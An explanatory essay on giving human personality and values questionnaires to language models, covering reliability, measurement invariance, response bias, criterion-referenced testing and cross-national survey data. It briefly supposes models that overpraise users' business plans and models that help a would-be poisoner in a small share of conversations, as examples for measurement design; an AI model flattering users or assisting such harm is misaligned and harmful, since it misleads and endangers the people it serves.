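# Measuring AI models on human traits that do not distinguish people

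## What a trait score measures and three ways it can carry no signal

Psychologists use personality tests to place people on scales such as extraversion, conscientiousness or emotional stability. Most of these tests are questionnaires in which a person reads short statements, marks how well each one fits, and receives a score for each scale. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and published the scores as descriptions of the models. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this work, most researchers administered an established human questionnaire directly.

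Psychologists built those tests to tell people apart, and some scales do that badly or not at all. For example, a scale might have ten statements about minding when a child gets hurt. Nearly every adult would agree strongly with nearly all of them, so nearly all human scores would fall between 47 and 50 out of 50. If a researcher gave the statements to a language model and it scored 41, one reader might conclude that the score is meaningless because the scale cannot tell people apart, while another might find it alarming because hardly any adult scores so low. Which of them is right depends on why the scale fails to tell people apart and on what the researcher wanted to find out about the model.

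### How a trait test works

*LLMs Aren’t Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists six features that many psychological definitions of a trait include: it is internal to the person, stays fairly stable over time, holds across situations, differs between people, influences behaviour, and summarises that behaviour well. A trait dimension is the scale from low to high on which a test places respondents by their answers or behaviour.

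The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of test statements, called items. Its 50-item questionnaire covers the Big Five, the five broad dimensions that psychologists most often use to describe personality, with ten items for each. People rate every item from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". For five of the extraversion items, such as "Am the life of the party", agreement counts towards the trait. The other five, such as "Don't talk a lot", are reverse-keyed, so agreement counts against it. "Very Accurate" earns 5 points on an ordinary item and 1 point on a reverse-keyed one. The ten values add up to a trait score between 10 and 50.

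The reverse-keyed items guard against people who agree with everything. Someone who marks "Very Accurate" fifty times gets 25 + 5 = 30 for extraversion, the exact middle of the scale. This works less well when a trait has unequal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items. Emotional stability has two ordinary items and eight reverse-keyed ones, so the same person scores 18. Intellect has seven and three, so they score 38. They appear nervous and intellectual only because they agreed with every item. Psychologists call the tendency to pick one end of the scale regardless of the item a response bias.

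A score of 30 means little until somebody compares it with other scores. People already make a comparison when they answer the questionnaire, because IPIP instructs them to describe themselves "in relation to other people you know of the same sex". After scoring, their results are compared with norms, which are tables of how a reference population scored. *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Twomey and Johnson, 2022) provides separate norms for three age groups, based on 18,591 people. Norms can be misleading. The critique *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)* examined a 344-item clinical test and concluded that its outdated American norms make nearly everyone look disordered. IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* warns that most norms mislead, and that a teacher who tests a class should compare each student with that class. It is far from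 obvious which group a language model should be compared with.

The way psychologists choose test items also tends to remove whatever people have in common. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) recommends writing at least twice as many items as the final scale needs, trying them on a few hundred respondents, and discarding the poor ones. One check is the discrimination index, which is the share of high scorers who endorse an item minus the share of low scorers who do. If 80% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers endorse "Start conversations", the index is 0.5. If 98% of both groups endorse an item, the index is zero, and Boateng and colleagues advise removing the item. They also consider deleting items whose correlation with the rest of the scale is below 0.30. As a result, a property that almost every adult shares will hardly appear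 in a finished personality test, even if it would matter a great deal if a machine lacked it.

Four further terms describe how far to trust the result. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than error. Psychologists assess it by checking whether the same person gets a similar score twice, whether two versions of the test agree, and whether the items of one scale agree with each other. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is supposed to measure. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, treats it as an argument for a particular interpretation of the scores, which researchers have to make again when the respondent is a machine. Consistent scores are not enough to support that interpretation. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time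 but reveals little about the water.

A simpler kind of evidence is known-groups validity, which means the test separates groups that people already expect to differ. Boateng and colleagues checked this for a scale of household water insecurity in Kenya. As expected, households with *E. coli* in their drinking water had higher average scores than households without it.

A test has measurement invariance across two populations if respondents with the same amount of the trait tend to give the same answers, whichever population they belong to. Answering "Very Inaccurate" to the IPIP item "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" suggests shyness in a person, but from a language model it may reflect only that models do not go to parties. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* examined invariance between people and models on this same 50-item test and found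 that the models tended to agree with items in a way that would be highly unusual in people.

### How researchers give the test to a model

To give a language model a questionnaire, researchers turn it into a prompt, the text to which the model responds. The neutral template in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) opens with a statement that the model is completing a psychometric questionnaire and must reply with a single integer. The questionnaire's own instructions, the response scale and the item follow. Some researchers send each item separately. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues did this with seven questionnaires and nine models, and carried nothing over from one item to the next. A model tested this way cannot look back at its earlier answers and deliberately stay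 consistent with them, as a person can.

Researchers then need to extract an answer. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, constrained the output of the open-source models and searched the text of the proprietary ones for a valid option. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured the probability of each option instead of using a written answer.

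A model usually picks its words partly at random, so one pass through the questionnaire is not enough. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports 30 runs of each of 344 items on 25 models, about 258,000 answers in all. Agreement between runs depends on a setting called temperature, which controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero the answers barely change, so near-perfect agreement may reflect the setting more than the model. Thirty runs of one model are also not equivalent to 30 respondents, and Lin warns against analysing a thousand answers from one model as if a thousand participants had given them.

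Models also decline to answer. Shao and colleagues tried each item up to five times and still had no valid answer for 13.32% of them, counting outright refusals, statements that an item does not apply to an AI, and unusable output. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.81% of items unanswered and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 1.94%. About a quarter of the answers on IPIP extraversion were missing, against fewer than 3.4% on social dominance or sadistic impulse. Shao and colleagues averaged the valid answers that remained, which is common and reasonable, but it means that two models' extraversion scores can rest on different items. The retry rule also hides some refusals, because an item that a model refused four times and answered on the fifth attempt counts as answered.

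Wording and layout affect models' scores more than people's. According to IPIP, small changes in procedure, such as the order of items or the number of response options, have little effect on research results in studies of people. Schwager and colleagues tested 13 small open models (up to 14 billion parameters), each playing an assigned persona, with prompts that differed in form but not in meaning. Switching between equivalent prompts moved the distribution of answers by roughly half a step to a full step on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols (1 to 5, or A to E) shifted answers more than paraphrasing the items did. Larger models may be more consistent. Shao and colleagues saw relatively small changes in GPT-5.4's scores between two versions of their instructions, but bigger ones in several other models. Consistency can't be assumed without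 testing, so a score from a single prompt has an error of unknown size.

### Three reasons for a missing human signal

A trait dimension's human signal is the evidence that the dimension distinguishes people. When a comparison of group averages shows no difference, the dimension can appear to have no human signal. That result has at least three possible causes, with very different consequences.

A trait score may carry no signal because people hardly vary on the trait. The statements about a hurt child are one example, and body temperature, which differs by only a degree or so among healthy people, is another. In such cases the attribute exists and the instrument responds to it, but people fall within a narrow range of the scale.

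A trait can vary widely among people without differing between groups. Extraversion scores run from very low to very high, but if the same people are sorted by whether their birthdays fall on odd or even dates, the two groups' average scores will agree apart from chance. That would count against the extraversion test only if there had been good reason to expect a difference, as with the contaminated water in Kenya. The signal is missing for this trait and this set of groups, and the same trait may well differ between other groups.

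A trait score can also carry no signal because its items are unrelated to one another. Suppose a questionnaire adds up liking spicy food, keeping receipts and sleeping with the window open. People's totals will differ, and some people will reliably get the same total a month later. But keeping receipts doesn't predict sleeping with the window open, so the total doesn't measure any one trait that people could have more or less of.

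To tell these situations apart, a researcher has to check the spread of individual scores and the correlations between items as well as the averages. A narrow spread suggests that people hardly vary on the trait. A wide spread with equal group averages suggests that the groups do not differ, provided the items correlate with one another. If the spread is wide but the items do not correlate, the dimension itself is in doubt. When almost everyone gives the same answer to every item, however, there is too little variation to produce clear correlations, so even a good scale can look incoherent.

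The same three situations arise in a model panel, a set of models that researchers test together, treating each model as one respondent. Models may hardly vary on a trait. For example, the 2025 review reports that modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

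Models may also differ from one another without separating cleanly into groups. Shao and colleagues detected differences between their nine models on 19 of 20 dimensions. When they grouped the models by whether the provider was based in China, the groups differed on some dimensions but overlapped, and some pairs from opposite groups were closer than pairs from the same group. One group had only three models and the other six, so the comparison is weak evidence for any claim about Chinese models in general.

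*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes a short Big Five test of conversational agents whose items lacked coherence. The analysis sorted them into groups that made no sense, the first of which mixed items from extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness. In the panel of 244 models, four of the five dimensions collapsed into one. Meyer and colleagues found a more basic problem in 56 instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and act as assistants. Models that agreed more with the ordinary items of a Big Five scale also tended to agree more with its reverse-keyed items, the opposite of the human pattern. Five of the 56 gave the same answer to every item. The items in such data do correlate, but because of a response bias rather than the trait.

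### How large a small share is

Researchers often express the size of group differences as a share of all the variation in scores:

share between groups = between / (between + within)

"Between" is the variance of the group averages around the overall average. "Within" is the variance of individual scores around their own group's average. If two groups have equal size and equal spread, and their averages are d within-group standard deviations apart, each average is d/2 from the overall average. In squared units of that standard deviation, the between part is d²/4 and the within part is 1, so the share is d² / (d² + 4).

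If the share is 3%, then d² = 4 × 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.124, and d is about 0.35. If extraversion scores within each group had a standard deviation of 7 points on the 10-to-50 scale, the averages would differ by about two and a half points. That is a small difference by the thresholds in *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric validation of the Chichewa (Malawi) PedsQL™ 4.0*, a validation study of a children's health questionnaire. With bell-shaped distributions, though, a random member of the higher group would still outscore a random member of the lower group about 60% of the time. The gap is more visible at high scores, where about 5% of the higher group but only 2.3% of the lower group would be more than two standard deviations above the lower group's average. Even a d of 0.8, which is on the border of large by the same thresholds, gives a share of only 14%. So a small share cannot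 show by itself that groups are the same. To show that, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a limit fixed in advance.

The figure of 0.35 applies to two equal groups and does not carry over to the 244 models, although the share of variation between models was also 3%. Variation within a country reflects differences among its inhabitants, whereas variation within a model comes from repeated runs, changes of prompt or differences between items, depending on the design. Raising the temperature adds randomness within each model, which can shrink the share of variation between models even when their averages don't change. The source of the variation within models also helps explain how a panel can show a tiny share between models while Shao and colleagues find differences almost everywhere. They asked whether the gaps between models exceed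 the variation from one run to the next, which was small, and a highly repeatable difference can still account for little of the total variation.

### Three questions about a model

A researcher who scores a model may want to know where the model stands on the scale, whether it differs from people, or whether it differs from other models. Only the last two questions require variation in scores. A researcher can find where one model stands without it, just as a doctor can read one patient's temperature without measuring other patients. But the scale must be valid, so that its numbers mean something for a model.

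Lin (2026) sets similar requirements in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. A study of a single model needs evidence of reliability and of sensible structure among the items, but measurement invariance does not apply to it. Researchers may need to establish invariance before they interpret differences between models, or between versions of one model, as differences in the trait. They must establish it before they compare scores between models and people. For that comparison, the items must form the same groups in both populations, and the same level of the trait must lead to the same choice on the answer scale.

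The score of 41 from the model discussed earlier is still informative even though people hardly vary, scoring 47 to 50. The narrow human range makes the model's difference from people easier to see, but it also makes standardised differences easy to misread. If the human standard deviation is one point, a gap of eight points becomes eight standard deviations only because people are so alike, so it is better to report the raw points. Invariance is a harder problem. If two of the ten statements mention a turning stomach or a racing heart, a model that marks both "Very Inaccurate" because it has no body loses eight points on those two items. That would explain the entire gap between 49 and 41, even if the model had no less concern for children.

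If people had varied widely on the trait but, for example, national averages had been the same, the researcher could still study all three questions. The only thing the researcher could not do is describe the model as closer to one nation than to another on that trait.

Incoherent items are the most serious of the three problems. If the items don't measure a single trait in people, a model's total score can't be interpreted, either on its own or in comparison with anyone else's. The individual answers can still be informative. If a model agrees that it would ignore a hurt child, that is worth knowing whether or not the answer correlates with the other nine. In principle, items that don't form a coherent scale in people might still form one among models, but only data from models could show that.

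## The theoretical case for and against requiring human differences

One possible rule for choosing which traits to test in language models is to use only traits that distinguish people. A supporter of this rule can argue that a test gets its meaning from the people on whom psychologists calibrated it, and that nobody can validate a test on which everyone scores the same. But specialists in educational testing have argued that an exam that checks whether pupils meet a standard can be good even if the whole class passes. Some recent critics would rather stop giving human tests to models altogether and look for traits that distinguish models from one another.

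### Why a test might need human differences

Psychologists validate tests largely through correlations, which require scores that vary. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a creativity test whose scores correlate 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, squaring that correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then creativity probably accounts for at least 36% of the variation, which would put its true share between 36% and 84%. If everyone had got the same creativity score, neither correlation could have been calculated.

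Differences between groups can also provide evidence that a scale is valid. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave validated a scale of attitudes towards the church by showing that church members scored differently from people who did not go to church. According to Cronbach and Meehl, finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the scale. They would also have distrusted a scale that separated the two groups almost perfectly, because some people attend a church they do not much like.

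However, Cronbach and Meehl list several other kinds of evidence, including correlations with other tests, stability over time, the effect of an experiment on scores, and observation of how people arrive at their answers. The lack of a relationship can also support a test. In another of their examples, scores on a test of anxiety correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This could be because the test measures academic ambition, but that explanation becomes less likely if the scores are unrelated to social class and career aims.

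A trait can be worth measuring even if it does not separate groups of people. When theory predicts a group difference and none appears, other evidence may outweigh its absence. It still seems right to require that scores vary with something, because otherwise researchers have nothing to check them against.

The rule is also more convincing when a researcher uses the name of a human trait to describe a model. If someone calls a model neurotic, readers will expect it to behave as neurotic people do, and we know how neurotic people behave only because psychologists have compared them with calmer people. Readers would learn very little about the model from the word without that research.

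### Reliability depends on who takes the test

A supporter of the rule could fall back on reliability. If a test can't rank people consistently, it may seem unwise to expect it to rank models. The usual formula shows why this does not follow:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

True variance is the variance scores would have without measurement error. A scale with an error variance of 4 gives scores that are typically off by about 2 points. If people are very alike, with a true variance of 1, the scale's reliability is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. If models differ much more, with a true variance of 16, its reliability is 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.80, even though the scale is no more precise.

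Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, uses "absolute reliability" for the amount of error in the scores and "relative reliability" for the ratio above. Researchers usually report the ratio, which can be lower among university students than among other people of the same age simply because students are more alike.

The example assumes that the error is the same size in people and models, which researchers would have to check. If the error comes from random variation between runs, they can reduce it by averaging. Averaging 16 runs cuts the error variance from 4 to 0.25, so even a true variance of 1 gives a reliability of 0.80. Averaging does not remove an error that recurs in every run, such as the effect of a particular prompt.

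A reliability of 0.80 among models does not show that they differ in the trait, either. "True" variance in this formula includes any stable difference, so a consistent response bias can count towards it.

Some of the most dependable effects in psychology are poor measures for ranking people. In the Stroop task, people report the colour in which a colour word appears. Nearly everyone responds more slowly when the word "red" appears in blue than when it appears in red. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, mention a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known experiments and every attempt to replicate the Stroop effect succeeded.

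Hedge and colleagues tested whether the size of the slowdown also distinguishes people. Each student in two groups of about 50 completed 720 Stroop trials and repeated the session three weeks later. The retest reliability of the slowdown was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other. For the extra errors on mismatched words, it was 0.48 and 0.44. The same students also filled in an impulsivity questionnaire designed to tell people apart, and the reliability of its five scales ranged from 0.70 to 0.89.

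Noise alone does not explain these results. In the flanker task, students report the direction of an arrow while neighbouring arrows point the same or the opposite way. In the first group, the slowdown caused by opposing arrows had a smaller typical error than response times on the easy trials (15 milliseconds against 24), but it was also less reliable (0.40 against 0.74), because students differed much less in their slowdown than in their overall speed. In a third group, students identified large letters made up of small letters. They were consistently faster at recognising the large letter than the small ones, but the retest reliability of that advantage was zero.

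Many of the effects that experimenters find easiest to reproduce do not reliably distinguish people, a pattern known as the reliability paradox. Experimenters prefer tasks in which everyone reacts alike, because differences between people make an average effect harder to detect. Questionnaire designers, by contrast, discard items that everyone answers alike. A rule that admitted only traits with high human reliability would exclude many of these easily reproduced effects, including some that could be interesting to look for in a model.

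A low reliability coefficient can also result from the task's design, so dropping a trait because of one may be premature. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023) estimated that standard versions of such tasks need about 420 trials to reach a reliability of 0.8. They redesigned the tasks, for example by sometimes asking for a second response based on the information that people had just tried to ignore. Two of the new versions gave reliable scores in under 100 trials.

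Low reliability also makes groups look more alike than they are. Several papers have stated the opposite, and Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, correct them with simulations and a short derivation. For groups that researchers can identify without error, such as a treatment group and a control group, the formula is:

observed difference = true difference × √reliability

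If the true scores of two groups differ by 0.8 standard deviations, a test with a reliability of 0.20 will show a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations in observed scores, and a test with a reliability of 0.80 will show about 0.72. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 245 people with the less reliable test and about 61 with the other. A study that finds no difference between two groups may therefore have used a test too unreliable for its sample size.

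Hedge and colleagues suggested that tasks with poor reliability might still be useful for comparing groups, particularly if one group is at an extreme. This holds when the difference is large enough, and it matters for comparing models with people. Random error widens the spread of a group's scores but does not shift their average. In the example with a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, human scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 points. A model that scores eight points below the average person is about 3.6 standard deviations away. So a scale that can hardly rank people can still show that a model is unlike nearly all of them, provided its items work the same way for models and people.

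### Testing against a standard

Teachers often care more about whether pupils have learned something than about who learned it best. In 1963 Robert Glaser introduced criterion-referenced testing, which compares a pupil's work with a fixed standard. A norm-referenced test compares it with the work of others who took the same test. According to *Popham on the Types of Test*, the main difference between the two is how educators interpret the result. A pupil who gets 18 of 20 sums right passes if the pass mark is 16, but may still be in the bottom half of the class.

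ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* reports that Glaser's idea attracted little interest until 1969, when Popham and Husek published an article on its practical implications. They argued that a criterion-referenced test does not need a spread of scores. If a teacher explains long division well, the whole class may get 20 out of 20. The true variance is then zero, so the reliability is zero too, and by the usual item statistics the teacher should discard every question, even though the test has shown that the class can do long division.

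Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, considers this kind of argument a mistake. A particular class may all get the same score, but both item and total scores must vary across the population the test was designed for. Pupils who have not yet learned long division would presumably get low scores, and if they also got 20 out of 20, something would be wrong with the test. The disagreement seems smaller than it first appears, because the case for doing without a spread of scores is about the pupils who happen to take the test, while Woodson's objection is about everyone who might take it.

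A test of this kind needs a standard, and for many personality traits there isn't one. Nobody knows how extraverted a language model ought to be. Standards for other kinds of conduct are easy to state, such as never inventing the dose of a medicine. Standards can also come from observing people. A hospital might require a chatbot to miss no more warning signs than an experienced nurse. The hospital would need to know how many signs experienced nurses typically miss, but not whether some miss more than others.

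Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, notes that some who took up Glaser's idea emphasised absolute standards, while others emphasised precise descriptions of the behaviour under test. A precise description can make a list of items useful even if they do not form a coherent scale. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish construct validity from content validity, which a test has if its items are a proper sample of the tasks that interest the researcher. For example, a test might list twenty dangerous mistakes that a medical chatbot could make, where making one mistake does not predict making another. A total of three would show that the chatbot failed three of the twenty checks, although it would not measure a trait of carelessness, and a hospital may reasonably decide that no failures are acceptable.

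### Which population has to vary

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) call a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. This definition does not mention differences between people. They think researchers should study how the attribute affects the answers rather than how it relates to other attributes.

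The definition leaves open where the variation has to occur. It makes more sense to ask whether scores would change if the attribute changed, which a researcher can test by changing it, than to require variation among the people who take the test. Under that requirement, a thermometer would stop being valid in a room full of healthy people with the same temperature.

Cronbach and Meehl recommend something similar when differences between individuals are hard to assess without the test itself. The experimenter tries to produce a change within a person and checks whether the scores change too. They also cite Porteus, who found that patients who had had brain surgery did worse on a maze test but not on conventional verbal tests, and concluded that the maze was a better measure of the ability to plan.

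Language models are much easier to change than people. A researcher who wanted to validate a test of callousness could train one copy of a model to behave callously, leave another copy alone, and see whether the test separates them. The training material should not resemble the test, or the altered copy may learn only which answers to give. If the test separates the copies, the researcher has evidence that its scores respond to callousness, even if no two people have ever scored differently on it. Woodson's condition would also hold, as long as the test was designed for a population that includes both kinds of model.

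Human variation may not be sufficient, either. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that when a trait explains differences between people, that explanation does not apply to any individual person. Extraversion might explain why Anna goes to more parties than Ben without being a mechanism inside Anna that makes her go. To draw conclusions about causes within an individual, researchers have to model what happens within that individual. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people differ in extraversion, but that does not mean a language model's high score reveals anything about what drives that model.

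### Whether models should take human tests at all

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) reject the practice more broadly in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They argue that treating a model's results on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing exists. They compare it to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

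Their main argument is that every step in constructing a personality test depends on people. Psychologists derive the traits from human behaviour, select items for a particular group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and confirm their choice on a second sample from that group before using the scores to predict what someone will do. A language model belongs to none of these groups, so nobody can assume that the items reflect the same traits in it.

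Sühr and colleagues express the link between an item and a trait with a simple equation:

answer = a + b × trait + error

Here a is the item's starting level and b is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Suppose that for people a is 1 and b is 0.8, so someone with a trait level of 3 gives an average answer of 3.4. If models have the same b but a starting level of 0, a model with the same trait level gives an average answer of 2.4. Researchers could still compare such models with one another, but comparing their answers with people's would be off by one point. If b is zero for models, their answers do not depend on the trait and cannot be used to measure it. Full measurement invariance requires a, b and the distribution of the error to be the same for people and models.

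They also warn that a model's average resembling the human one is poor evidence of a human-like personality, because random answers can produce a similar average. On one Big Five questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, human averages range from 2.89 for negative emotionality to 3.66 for agreeableness. A model that answers at random would average about 3, and so would one that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced scale.

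Given these arguments, researchers cannot assume that a human test is valid for a model, but it may still be valid. Whether b is the same for people and models is an empirical question, and Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. They also allow for recalibrating existing tests for use on models, which is less radical than their title suggests. The heart monitor example is different because we know in advance that the robot has no pulse, whereas we do not know in advance whether a model has stable dispositions that resemble some human trait.

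Sühr and colleagues discuss an opposing view from the computer scientist Hardt, that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, have driven progress by letting researchers rank models, and that these rankings can be surprisingly stable. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order did not. Sühr and colleagues agree that such rankings are valuable, but point out that the stability holds for models trained on the same data and does not justify comparing models with people. Hardt's defence also gives little support to personality tests, because it justifies using benchmarks to find out which model is better at a task, and a more extraverted model is not better or worse than a less extraverted one.

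A stronger reply comes from what Cronbach and Meehl call the "bootstraps" effect. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils, but later they trusted the test more than the teachers. Similarly, the thermometer at first only had to agree roughly with what felt hot to the touch. A human questionnaire could be a crude first measure for language models that researchers later replace with a better one. This works only if researchers compare the scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as what the models do. Testing more models and checking the results only against other questionnaires will not show whether any of the questionnaires work.

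### Choosing traits on which models differ

Sühr and colleagues would like researchers to define new traits that distinguish models in meaningful ways. Anxiety and trust might be meaningless for models, while some traits that matter for models might make no sense for people. Defining new traits would avoid many of the problems with using questionnaires designed for people. By the reliability formula, it would also favour tests that rank models consistently.

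However, it is hard to say which models should count. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which are variants of a few originals. Suppose models come in two types whose true scores are ten points apart, and the test has an error variance of 4. In a panel with equal numbers of each type, the true variance is 25 and the reliability is 0.86. If 90% of the panel are variants of one type, the true variance falls to 9 and the reliability to 0.69, even though neither the test nor any of the models has changed. Models also change quickly, so a trait that separates this year's models may not separate next year's.

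The more serious drawback is that the method cannot find a fault that all models share. Suppose every model overpraises users' business plans to about the same degree. The models would score almost the same on flattery, so a researcher who selected items that separate models would discard the ones about flattery. Selecting traits on which people differ might work better here, because some people flatter much more than others. The surest method would be to compare the praise with an honest assessment of each plan, which requires no differences between models or between people.

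### Conduct that almost no person shows

The choice between these approaches matters most for behaviour that is extremely rare in people. Suppose a stranger says he wants to poison his wife and asks for a dose that doctors will not detect. One adult in a thousand would help him, and graders mistake 1% of refusals for help. If a researcher tests 1,000 adults, the graders will flag about eleven as helping, but about ten of those will have refused. The question is therefore almost useless for telling people apart, and a rule requiring human differences would exclude it.

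A question that does not distinguish people could still work very well on models, because a researcher can ask it many times. Suppose a model helps a would-be poisoner in 2% of conversations, and graders wrongly flag 1% of refusals as harmful. In 10,000 conversations, the graders will flag about 298 answers, of which 200 are harmful and 98 are refusals. For a model that never helps, they will flag about 100. That gap is much too large to be due to chance, and the researcher can reread the flagged answers to remove the mistakes. A rate of 2% could also do a lot of damage in a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

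The objections to human tests are weak here because the researcher observes the harmful answer directly and does not infer a human trait from it. The objections would apply if someone described the model as psychopathic, since that word implies a pattern of feelings and behaviour for which the harmful answers alone are weak evidence.

A researcher interested only in differences between models would wrongly drop the question if every model helped the poisoner in 2% of conversations, or if no model ever helped. Even if a model never helps in 10,000 independent attempts, its true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, and the next model may be worse. The researcher should also check the graders by putting the question to a copy of the model trained to help poisoners. If the graders flag nothing there either, the original zero is more likely to reflect their failure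 to detect help than the model's behavior.

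## Population surveys: how much values and personality differ between human groups

Almost everyone would refuse to help a stranger poison his wife, but people differ a great deal on most of the traits that personality and values questionnaires measure. Large surveys suggest that the country someone lives in explains little of the difference in values and often even less of the difference in personality, although attitudes to sex are a clear exception. This matters for language models because researchers sometimes describe a model by the country whose average answers it most resembles.

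### How much countries differ in their values

Much of this research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten kinds of value, which includes benevolence, power, tradition and conformity. In some questionnaires, people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. In others, they read a description of a person, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate how similar they are to that person.

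Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets, each with a different measure of values. The Schwartz Value Survey covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the Portrait Values Questionnaire covered 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey covered 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries. Overall, there was more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, reported that country explains only 2–12% of the variation on average.

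Suppose that national averages follow a bell curve. If 2% of the total variance lies between countries, two countries picked at random would differ on average by about 0.16 standard deviations, measured by the spread of people within a country. At 12%, they would differ by about 0.42.

Fischer and Schwartz found that values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships were highly important everywhere, and that people largely agreed about them. Two of the reasons for a missing human signal seem to apply to these values, since people differ little on them both within and between countries. Measuring a shared national culture requires values on which people agree within a country but differ from people elsewhere. Only conformity values, which include obedience and self-discipline, looked like good candidates.

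If differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation in answers, this could be an artefact of how people answer. If Swedes compare themselves with other Swedes and Indians with other Indians, both groups may call themselves average even if they differ. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both this effect and national habits in using the answer scale as explanations for their results.

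People may also agree about a value in the abstract but disagree about what it requires. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to list situations in which particular values mattered to them, and found several meaningful differences between the countries. In a second study, 677 participants could still match examples from abroad to the right value. Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less strongly. So if a language model rates equality as very important, researchers still need to ask what it would treat as unequal.

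### Personality as a yardstick

There is no agreed threshold for how much of the variance in people's values culture must explain before it can be said to determine them. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* therefore uses personality as a benchmark, because culture arguably does not determine it. Among 144,857 workers in 31 major language groups, language group explained 7–17% of the variance in values and 3–12% of the variance in personality traits. The difference was not statistically significant.

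This is weaker evidence of equality than the number of workers suggests. The range for values is higher at both ends, and the comparison depends on only 31 groups and a limited number of dimensions, no matter how many people are in each group. Grouping people by language can also hide national differences, because differences between Spanish-speaking countries, for example, count as variation within one group. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that culture shapes values strongly and personality hardly at all.

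Country can explain an even smaller share of the variance in personality. *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017) analysed 130,602 people from 22 countries who had answered a 120-item online questionnaire that divides each of the Big Five into six narrower traits. Country explained 1.8% of the variance in these 30 traits on average, from 0.5% for friendliness to 5.3% for liberalism, which belongs to openness. Liberalism was the only trait above 5%, the study's threshold for a meaningful difference. Sex explained more than 5% of the variance in six traits.

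The respondents were volunteers who had found an English-language website, and most were young. Malaysians and Finns who answer a survey on such a site may be more alike than Malaysians and Finns in general, so 1.8% could be too low for whole populations.

The order of countries is also unstable. Kajonius and Mac Giolla compared their national averages with those from an earlier large study that included 16 of the same countries, and the correlations ranged from 0.32 for agreeableness to 0.54 for openness. Scandinavian countries were the most extraverted in earlier research but were in the lower half here. Each country had more than 1,000 respondents, so sampling error would typically move an average by no more than about 0.03 standard deviations. Differences in who takes part and in the questionnaire probably matter more, and even small ones can reorder countries whose averages are this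 close.

### Attitudes on which countries do differ

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared 86,272 people from 60 countries in the World Values Survey on 22 measures, including values, moral attitudes and trust. For each pair of countries, they calculated how much the distributions of answers overlapped. Identical distributions overlap by 100%. Two bell curves with equal spread still overlap by 80% when their averages differ by 0.5 standard deviations.

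The average overlap between two countries was 84%, and the average difference was 0.39 standard deviations. By the bell-curve reasoning above, that difference corresponds to a country share of roughly 11%, which is close to the top of the range for values. The overlap and the share describe much the same result, but the overlap makes the similarity between countries easier to see.

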